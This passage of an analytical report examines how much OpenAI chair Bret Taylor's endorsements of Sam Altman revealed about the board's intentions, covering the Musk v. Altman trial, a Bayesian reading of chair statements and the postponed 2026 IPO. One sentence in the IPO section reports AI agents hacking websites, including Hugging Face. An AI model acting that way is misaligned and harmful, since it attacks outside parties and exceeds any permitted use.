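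Taylor's description of the findings was kinder to Altman. He told reporters that it was "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). But directors will naturally stop trusting a chief executive they think is misleading them, so the phrase leaves out the cause of the breakdown. Taylor was also fair to the old directors, saying the review had found that they acted in good faith.

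OpenAI did not publish the full report. The review committee, which had consisted of Taylor and Summers when it hired WilmerHale, released the summary and recommended that the board endorse Altman's return. Outsiders therefore have to rely partly on Taylor's judgement of what the lawyers found. In *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, Gerut (2024) described the directors as trying to move past a tumultuous period, which would have been harder if they had published the full report.

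The board expressed "full confidence" in Altman and Brockman, and Taylor said the decision that they were "the right leaders for OpenAI" was unanimous. This is the most informative of his endorsements because he was announcing a joint decision made after an investigation, and the board acted on it by giving Altman back his board seat. D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman less than four months earlier, presumably supported the decision.

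### Altman's investments and the April statement

In June 2024 the *Journal* examined Altman's investments, then worth at least $2.8 billion, and asked whether they conflicted with OpenAI's interests. Taylor responded that Altman had "consistently followed policies and been transparent about his investments" and was "fully focused on his role as CEO", Quartz reported. Taylor also pointed to the audit committee that reviewed such conflicts.

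Someone with access to OpenAI's records could check Taylor's claim that Altman had "consistently" followed its policies, so the claim is more useful than an opinion about his leadership. But it is unclear what period Taylor meant. The board had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy only three months earlier, so "consistently" covered either a very short time or also the years before the firing. Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, had said on a podcast that Altman never told the old board he owned OpenAI's startup fund.

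Most of the dealings that worried people in 2026, including the proposed investments in Helion and Stoke Space, also came after June 2024, so Taylor could not have been vouching for them then.

In April 2026 the *Journal* wrote again about Altman's investments, this time with more troubling examples. In a one-sentence statement, Taylor called Altman "uniquely qualified to be leading this company". He did not directly address the talk of a successor, mention the investments, or repeat that Altman had followed the rules.

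Taylor's silence about the investments may simply have been legal caution. Musk's lawsuit was due to go to trial at the end of the month, and Altman's dealings were bound to come up. A lawyer would probably have advised Taylor, a likely witness, to say as little about them as possible. He may also have felt unable to defend Altman's conduct as firmly as he had in 2024, but this is less likely given that he told the court in May that Altman was "forthright" about his involvement in other companies.

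Companies use the phrase "uniquely qualified" loosely. OpenAI's old board applied it to Murati when appointing her interim chief executive, then replaced her within days. The phrase therefore doesn't settle the question of succession, even though it literally implies that nobody else, including Taylor, is as well suited to the job.

Taylor also spoke only for himself in April 2026, describing what he had seen of Altman's work. In March 2024 he had reported the board's unanimous view. The difference may mean nothing, since a chair does not need to call a board meeting before answering a reporter, but his statement does not show whether the other directors agreed with him.

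### Taylor's testimony

Taylor was the first witness OpenAI called when it began its defence on May 11 (Lopatto, 2026). He finished testifying the next morning, just before Altman took the stand. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) describes his account of Altman's leadership as more positive than what the jury had heard before. Taylor said Altman "has done a great job as CEO", according to The Slop's *Altman takes the stand, calls Musk's departure a morale boost*.

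In April Taylor had praised Altman as the right person for OpenAI's "next chapters". In court he praised what Altman had already done, which is unsurprising in a trial about the past, so his testimony adds little about whether the board wanted Altman to lead the company through its IPO.

Much of the rest of Taylor's evidence concerned OpenAI rather than Altman. He said he was surprised when a consortium led by Musk's company xAI tried to buy OpenAI in February 2025. Musk was already suing over OpenAI's nonprofit mission, and *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company* (Hairsine, 2026) quotes Taylor as saying that an offer from for-profit investors "felt contradictory to the spirit of the lawsuit". The Foundation's directors turned the offer down because they did not think one person should control the mission.

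Taylor also said that OpenAI had made its content deal with Reddit to avoid litigation. This supports Altman's account of how the deal began, but it does not answer the main objection, that Altman helped negotiate with a company in which he owned a large stake.

He was frank about OpenAI's finances, describing the company as "decidedly not profitable". This helped OpenAI's defence, because Musk claimed that insiders had turned a charity into a source of personal wealth, and the jury heard that the business had not made any profit. The admission may therefore be weaker evidence of his credibility as a witness than it seems, even though most companies planning an IPO would rather talk about growth.

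Musk was asking the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their jobs, so anything less than full support from Taylor, OpenAI's chair, would have helped him. Lopatto thought Musk was also trying to make Altman a liability to the company. Taylor therefore had strong reasons to praise Altman in court, whatever the board was discussing in private.

Earlier on May 11, Ilya Sutskever had given the jury a very different account. In 2023 he had written a report for the other directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). Altman disagreed and blamed his firing on miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, much as the WilmerHale summary had.

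Taylor and Sutskever could both have been telling the truth. Sutskever had worked with Altman since 2015 and was describing events before the firing, while Taylor became chair afterwards. Altman may have been more open with a new board that had stricter rules and was watching him closely. The jury did not have to choose between their accounts, because it decided Musk had sued too late.

### How much an endorsement is worth

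Bayes' rule is a formula for working out how far new evidence should change a belief. The change depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false, so evidence that is almost as likely either way should hardly change the belief.

Suppose someone is 90% sure that a board is content with its chief executive and sees a 10% chance that the directors are quietly preparing a replacement. Suppose also that the chair would publicly praise the chief executive 95% of the time in the first case and 80% of the time in the second. (All these numbers are invented.) Once the chair has offered praise, the probability that the board is content is:

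(0.95 × 0.90) ÷ (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.855 ÷ 0.935 ≈ 0.914

The person's confidence rises from 90% to about 91%. Out of 1,000 such boards, 900 would be content, and 855 of their chairs would offer praise. The other 100 would be preparing a change, and 80 of their chairs would offer praise too. So 855 of the 935 chairs who offered praise would have content boards.

A chair has good reasons to support a chief executive who is about to leave, so the 80% figure is less surprising than it may seem. Expressing doubts publicly could unsettle staff and customers, weaken the company in negotiations and alert the chief executive before a successor is ready. Taylor saw in 2023 how much damage a badly prepared change of chief executive could do.

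Declining to praise the chief executive would be far more revealing than praising him. On the same numbers, it would reduce confidence that the board was content from 90% to 69%. Reporters and investors know this, so even an unhappy chair is likely to say something kind.

A more specific answer would also be better evidence, because most chairs would be reluctant to tell a lie that might soon come out. The next table splits the same 95% and 80% by whether the chair also denies that the board is looking for a replacement.

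| Chair's response | Probability if the board is content | Probability if it is preparing a change | Resulting belief that the board is content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise and a specific denial | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Praise alone | 60% | 70% | 89% |
| No praise | 5% | 20% | 69% |

Taylor only praised Altman. On these numbers, his statement would make it very slightly less likely that the board was content, because the chair of a content board would more often have added a denial. This result depends entirely on the invented figures, and slightly different ones would make it slightly more likely that the board was content. Either way, the statement should not change anyone's mind very much.

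Taylor may also have had nothing to deny, because the *Journal* had reported what shareholders were saying in private, and he might not have known whether that was true. He could still have said that the board was not looking for a new chief executive, but that might have drawn more attention to the story.

#### When chairs have backed a chief executive

Public support has sometimes come shortly before a chief executive's exit. At Boeing, Calhoun defended Muilenburg seven weeks before the board removed him and gave Calhoun the job.

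Wells Fargo's chair, Betsy Duke, went further than Taylor. In September 2018 the *New York Post* reported that the bank's directors had sounded out Gary Cohn, a former president of Goldman Sachs, about replacing the chief executive, Tim Sloan. Duke said the report was false and Sloan had the board's unanimous support. Sloan stepped down about six months later, under heavy pressure from politicians and regulators. Duke's denial may have been accurate when she made it, since the board could have changed its mind later.

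Tesla's chief executive, by contrast, stayed on after the chair publicly supported him. In May 2025 the chair, Robyn Denholm, denied a *Journal* report that the board had contacted recruitment firms about finding a successor to Musk, and said the directors were highly confident in him. Musk was still chief executive a year later, when he lost his case against OpenAI, KTVU reported.

These three cases cannot show how often chief executives leave after their board chairs endorse them. People tend to remember the endorsements that ended in embarrassment, and a chief executive who needs defending is already more likely than most to lose the job. A fair estimate would require comparing chief executives whose chairs defended them with others in similar trouble whose chairs stayed silent.

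OpenAI's history shows that a chair can also be wrong about what the other directors are planning. Sutskever spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman before the 2023 vote, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Brockman, who chaired the board at the time, said the directors had not involved him in the decision. If a reporter had asked him in October 2023 whether Altman had the board's support, he could have said yes in good faith.

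The same thing could in theory have happened to Taylor, because the other directors had enough votes to dismiss Altman without him.

Sutskever's reversal also suggests that a director can support Altman without trusting him. Five days after the firing, he voted to bring Altman back because he feared that OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed. "It was a Hail Mary," he told the court. He did not say that his opinion of Altman had improved. A director in 2026 might likewise have had doubts about Altman but thought that replacing him before an IPO would be worse.

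### Reasons to take Taylor at his word

Taylor supported Altman consistently for two and a half years, in messages to staff, in answers to reporters and in court. This is some evidence, but less than the number of statements might suggest. Four endorsements would raise a 90% belief to about 95% if they were independent and each was as informative as in the first calculation. They are not independent, because Taylor had the same reasons to be polite about the chief executive each time.

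His sworn testimony is better evidence. A witness is unlikely to be prosecuted for perjury for saying that someone has done "a great job", because that is an opinion. But "forthright" is closer to a factual claim, and Musk's lawyers had documents about Altman's dealings that they could have used to challenge it. If Taylor knew that Altman had hidden important investments from the board, he would have risked his own reputation by calling him forthright.

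He was also in a much better position to judge Altman than most shareholders were, because he had helped oversee the WilmerHale review and had worked with him for more than two years. He would probably have known about problems that newspapers never reported, and he kept supporting Altman.

The wording of the April statement is also slight evidence that Taylor did not expect to announce Altman's departure within months. He could have praised only Altman's record, but he added that Altman was the right person for OpenAI's "next chapters", which would have been embarrassing if the board had replaced Altman before the IPO.

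Musk's lawyers suggested that Taylor's board might not be truly independent of Altman, which would be a reason to discount all this. Altman testified that he had agreed to return in 2023 only if OpenAI got a new board that was stable and "would work with me", according to Local News Matters (2026). Askhoma's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* reports that Molo also presented in court texts between Altman, Taylor and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, from the weekend after the firing.

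Altman clearly had some say in who would oversee him, and Taylor may have been inclined to favour him from the start. But someone about to become chair would naturally talk to the chief executive whose return was under negotiation. Microsoft, which wanted Altman back, seems to have had little success in getting its candidates onto the board. Nadella testified that it had suggested 14 people and that only one, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, later joined.

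Taylor also had a personal reason to want Altman to stay. To replace Altman, Taylor would have had to either leave Sierra or find someone else for one of the hardest jobs in the industry. This could have made him too forgiving of Altman, but it also makes it less likely that he praised him while trying to take his job.

A board can want to keep its chief executive and still want him to spend less or give up some of his investments. Olson saw little chance of another dramatic termination, but she wrote two weeks after the April report that Altman's "pharaonic" spending was under scrutiny and that the directors might nudge him to change course. Taylor's statement could therefore have been entirely sincere even if he agreed with some of the shareholders' complaints.

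## Altman, the board and the delayed share sale after April 2026

OpenAI's board had several good opportunities to replace Altman between April and December 2026, and it kept him through a trial, a stock market filing and the loss of three senior executives. This is better evidence of its support than Taylor's praise. But OpenAI also postponed its IPO, so the directors did not have to decide that year whether Altman should lead the company through one.

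### The verdict in *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and sued in 2024. At trial he accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of unjust enrichment and of breaching a charitable trust, which means using a charity's money for something other than its purpose. He accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting them. He wanted up to $134 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit, the removal of Altman and Brockman from their posts, and an order undoing the 2025 restructuring, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

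Musk had revised these demands in early April. OpenAI (2026) answered them in a court filing on April 10, six days before the *Journal* named Taylor as a possible successor. Some shareholders may therefore have been asking who would run OpenAI if a judge removed its two best-known executives, which even an admirer of Altman could reasonably ask. But Jin and Clark did not make this connection and described the doubts as being about the IPO.

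On May 18 a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding (Michigan Public, 2026).

The verdict is not evidence about Altman's conduct either way. According to The Decoder (2026), the jurors answered only the questions about the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for suing, and did not consider Musk's accusations. The New York lawyer James Rubinowitz also said the case ended on timing, in Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging*.

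The deadlines also show that the jury's question had little to do with the doubts of 2026. OpenAI argued that any harm to Musk happened before a cut-off date, which differed for each claim. The American Bazaar gives the dates as August 5, 2021, November 14, 2021 and August 5, 2022. All three are before Altman first recommended Helion to the board, in late 2022, and before the board fired him a year later.

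Jurors heard a lot about Altman's honesty. Molo, Musk's lawyer, asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, and he said, "I believe so." Molo also said that Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who fired Altman, had accused him of creating a "toxic culture of lying". Altman replied that he was not aware of it "in those words", KTVU reported. He told the court that he had not been trying to deceive the old board and felt bad about the misunderstandings. A juror could have disbelieved Altman's testimony and still found that Musk had sued too late.

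Musk said the same day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. He dismissed the verdict as "a calendar technicality" in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact, DW reported. Appeals courts are generally reluctant to overturn such findings.

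It is unclear whether Musk filed the appeal. His company xAI appealed to the same court in July, but in a separate lawsuit that accused OpenAI of misappropriating trade secrets, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). If Musk appealed in the main case and won, his request to remove Altman could return to court.

A commentary from Fudan University judged that the ruling had weakened one of the biggest legal uncertainties facing OpenAI before a listing, even if appeals dragged on. The ruling also gave the board more freedom to dismiss Altman, since doing so during the trial would have looked like an admission. If the directors had only been waiting for the trial to end, they could have replaced him that summer.

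### The confidential S-1

OpenAI instead moved closer to a listing with Altman in charge. On June 8, three weeks after the verdict, it announced in a short statement, *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), that it had recently submitted a confidential S-1. OpenAI had not decided when to list and warned that it "may be a while", because some things it wanted to do would probably be easier as a private company. Filing early gave it the option of listing sooner.

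Anthropic had filed a week earlier. OpenAI was the last of three leading AI companies to start the process, according to Associated Press' *We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it* (2026). Stocktwits' *OpenAI Confidentially Files For US IPO* noted that earlier media reports had suggested OpenAI might list as soon as September. The statement was therefore already more cautious than many investors would have expected.

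The filing is modest evidence that the board wanted to keep Altman. An S-1 describes a company's top executives, so the draft presumably presented him as chief executive. A board that expected to replace him within weeks would have had good reason to wait to file. But a company can revise a confidential draft without outsiders noticing, so replacing Altman later would have required little more than some rewriting of the draft.

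When OpenAI files publicly, US securities law will require a majority of its directors to sign the registration statement, along with the chief executive and the finance chief, whereas a confidential draft needs no signatures. OpenAI must publish the statement at least 15 days before its roadshow, the meetings at which a company and its banks pitch the shares to investors. Until OpenAI does so, the public cannot read how it describes Altman's outside investments.

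### Two new directors from finance

On July 21 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both of its boards. NeoFeed, a Brazilian business site, pointed out that both men had led large listed companies and that OpenAI was trying to strengthen its governance before an IPO.

Vélez, a former partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, founded the digital bank Nubank in 2013, took it public in New York in 2021 and still runs it. Nubank now has more than 135 million customers, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He appears to be the only OpenAI director who has taken a company public as its chief executive, so he can tell the other directors what that requires of a chief executive.

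Vince has run BNY, a bank that looks after securities for investors, since 2022. He previously spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs, where his jobs included chief risk officer and treasurer. This experience would be particularly useful on the audit committee, which has to oversee the accounts and Altman's conflicts of interest.

In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) called the appointments the "clearest governance signal so far" that a listing was coming. Taylor said in his statement that the two men's experience would be invaluable as OpenAI served more businesses and people, but he did not mention an IPO.

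Vélez and Vince could help Altman prepare to run a public company, but they could also help the other directors judge whether he was suited to it. It is hard to guess whether they would support him. Vélez is a founder who still runs his own company, so he may sympathise with Altman. Vince runs a bank that has changed its chief executive many times in more than 240 years. OpenAI did not describe either appointment as a response to shareholders' doubts.

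### The departures of summer 2026

OpenAI lost three of its top business executives within about a month. Fidji Simo, Altman's second-in-command, stepped down in July because of illness but stayed on as an adviser. In August Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, announced he was leaving. The same week OpenAI said Denise Dresser, its chief revenue officer, was also leaving.

Greg Brockman called Dresser in August to tell her that her time at OpenAI was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*. She had been in the job for eight months and had previously run the workplace messaging company Slack. OpenAI replaced her with Dali Rajic, the former president and chief operating officer of Google's cybersecurity company Wiz.

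Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* attributes the changes mainly to strategy. One unnamed source said Brockman was building a leadership team that he hoped would push OpenAI past Anthropic in sales to businesses. Another called the departures a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. That may be fair to some of them, but it describes Simo's exit poorly, and supporters of a shake-up tend to speak badly of those who lose their jobs in it.

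Brockman was running product and also meeting more customers and OpenAI teams than ever before. He told reporters at a meeting in July that he had concentrated on computing and building the models in the previous year, but was now focused on the "compute-powered economy", which seems to mean how people and businesses use AI. He also wrote the blog post that explained Dresser's departure and introduced Rajic.

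### Did the board reduce Altman's role?

By the autumn Brockman was doing much of what a chief executive normally does. He had told a senior executive that she was losing her job, and he was rebuilding the sales leadership and courting customers. Axios' source described him as "a founder in founder mode". "Founder mode" is a Silicon Valley phrase for founders managing the details of a company themselves instead of leaving them to managers.

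The directors might have wanted this if they agreed with the shareholders that Altman was a poor fit for running a public company but feared a repeat of 2023. They could have left him his title, the fundraising and the public appearances, and given daily management to someone else. Investors would have got a more attentive manager, and the staff would have had no reason to revolt.

The order of events makes this less likely. Altman handed over many of his management duties when Simo joined in August 2025, eight months before the April report. Simo herself named Brockman as her stand-in for product, also before the report, and he kept the work when she could not return. None of these changes required the board to step in.

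Brockman, who followed Altman out of OpenAI in 2023, would also have been a strange choice for directors who wanted to keep Altman in check. The trial had damaged Brockman's reputation. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* described an entry in his private journal as the most damaging evidence against the company. In the entry, from November 2017, he wrote that OpenAI could not credibly claim to be committed to a nonprofit structure if it was going to become a benefit corporation within months. Directors who wanted to reassure public investors could have hired an experienced manager from outside.

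On the available evidence, the changes look more like Altman delegating to a close ally than the board taking work away from him. No published account appears to credit the board with them. Axios' sources credited Brockman and the company's strategy, and the article does not mention the directors. The directors may still have approved the changes, as boards usually do when a company replaces people this senior, or even encouraged them in private.

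Altman also kept control of some major decisions. In September he announced that OpenAI would not go public that year, and he told employees that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work. He probably would not have made those announcements if the board had sidelined him.

Delegating day-to-day management may still not satisfy the shareholders who doubted Altman. If they wanted a chief executive who enjoyed that work, they now had a president who did instead, and Altman would still have to answer to investors after a listing.

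### Why OpenAI did not list in 2026

OpenAI's plans for the listing slipped gradually.

| Date in 2026 | Source of the information | Expected listing |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | Reports of Altman's own preference | As early as the fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Before June 8 | Media reports | As soon as September 2026 |
| June 8 | OpenAI's statement | Undecided |
| June 25 | The *New York Times* | Probably 2027 |
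| July 21 | Bloomberg | As soon as 2027 |
| September 11 | Altman | "Not 2026" |
| November 18 | Altman | "At some point" |

Altman told *Fortune*'s editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. He said that "given everything happening with safety", this would be an "ill-advised moment" to do so, and that OpenAI felt no pressure to go public. He said the company still had work to do on safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend) and on how the industry and governments could cooperate. He also said OpenAI had discussed pausing when its models reached new levels of capability, Ma reported.

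*Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026) and *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) both repeated Altman's explanation that the delay was about safety. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) added, as Altman had, that markets were not to blame.

He could cite recent events. AI agents had hacked websites, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A researcher had resigned from Anthropic that week and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for slower progress, and Altman suggested that the leading companies might soon agree to slow down together.

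OpenAI's board also appears to have taken the subject seriously. In September, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. The Foundation praised him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate. He also advises the US government's centre for AI standards, where he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI.

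But OpenAI had also been losing safety staff. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, both left in the summer. Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist and former head of mission alignment, left a few months after testifying for OpenAI against Musk. Axios, citing Wired, described a messy reorganisation of the teams that align the company's most powerful models. The departures and reorganisation make Altman's explanation less flattering to him, but it could still be true, since a company with too few safety staff has more reason to slow down.

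OpenAI was already leaning towards a 2027 listing by June, so safety also cannot be the whole explanation. According to Ma, the *New York Times* reported then that a top consideration was the IPO of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company. SpaceX raised $85 billion, and its shares rose before falling quickly. Markets were generally unsettled, partly because of the war with Iran, and remained so in September. OpenAI hoped for a valuation of up to $1 trillion, so it had a lot to lose from listing at a bad time.

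The company's finances were another possible reason for the delay. Rogelberg, citing Ed Zitron, wrote that OpenAI made a net loss of $38.5 billion in 2025 and lost another $3.7 billion in the first three months of 2026. The 2026 loss is well under half the average quarterly loss in 2025, so one-off accounting charges may explain part of the 2025 total. OpenAI would still have had to defend these losses to public investors, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had reportedly doubted in the spring that the company was ready.

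Anthropic faced the same public alarm about AI, and Amodei was at least as outspoken about the dangers, yet the company listed in November, so safety fears did not rule out an IPO. Altman could reply that OpenAI's situation was different, or that Anthropic made a mistake. But he had an incentive to cite safety whatever his main reason was, because it makes a better impression than saying that investors might not pay enough.

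Most likely, OpenAI was already inclined to wait because of the markets and the state of its business, and the events of the summer made Altman willing to rule out an IPO in 2026. The delay could hold up a large part of the money that investors committed in March, because Amazon's last $35 billion depends on an IPO or a technological milestone.

The delay made the succession question much less urgent, because the doubts in the April report were about Altman leading OpenAI through an IPO. Friar got the later date she seems to have wanted. Neither Altman nor OpenAI appears to have said whether the directors chose to delay or accepted Altman's decision.

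Shareholders who had hoped to sell in a 2026 listing will have liked the delay less, since they now had to wait until 2027 at the earliest or find a private buyer. In the same interview, Altman defended OpenAI's unusual structure by saying it needed to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". This is consistent with the Foundation's mission, but it was unlikely to persuade investors who already doubted him.

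### OpenAI's leadership at the end of 2026

Altman and Brockman appeared together at the *New York Times*' DealBook Summit on November 18, the day Anthropic was due to set the price of its shares. Constantin (2026), in *Hard to imagine the AI industry without Jensen*, identified them as chief executive and president. Taylor was still the board's chair that month. Most of the changes since April were below the very top:

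| Role | Mid-April 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Board chair | Bret Taylor | Bret Taylor |
| Chief executive | Sam Altman | Sam Altman |
| President | Greg Brockman, covering product | Greg Brockman, in charge of product |
| Head of product and business | Fidji Simo, on leave | Simo is an adviser; Brockman runs product |
| Finance chief | Sarah Friar | Sarah Friar |
| Revenue chief | Denise Dresser | Dali Rajic |
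| Special projects | Brad Lightcap | Lightcap has left |

OpenAI was unlikely to list its shares before 2027. Altman said only that the company would go public at some point, and that valuations might rise and fall while the overall trend stayed strong.

Much of the conversation at the summit was about Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, one of OpenAI's largest investors, on November 12 and then offered to come back. Nearly 200,000 people signed a petition to reinstate him, but Nvidia's board refused. Altman credited Huang with making "one of the earliest big bets on us" but would not say whether Huang should return. Altman also said, apparently referring to his own firing, that he had not appreciated "everybody on Earth speculating with some random theory".

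Huang's exit matters to Altman's position because the *Journal* had reported in April that OpenAI's largest investors supported him. Nvidia still owns its shares, but the person who made its early bet on OpenAI no longer runs it, and his successor may feel less loyalty to Altman. Nvidia's directors also refused to reverse themselves under pressure, whereas OpenAI's directors did so in 2023. Nvidia's directors had an easier task because they faced a public petition, which is much less of a threat than the letter OpenAI's directors received from nine-tenths of the staff.

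It is unclear whether OpenAI's shareholders have raised the succession again. Constantin's summit report does not mention it, but shareholders discussed it privately in April and could have done so again without reporters finding out. They would have a strong reason to raise it in 2027 if OpenAI revives its plans to list, especially before the directors have to sign a public S-1 that names Altman.
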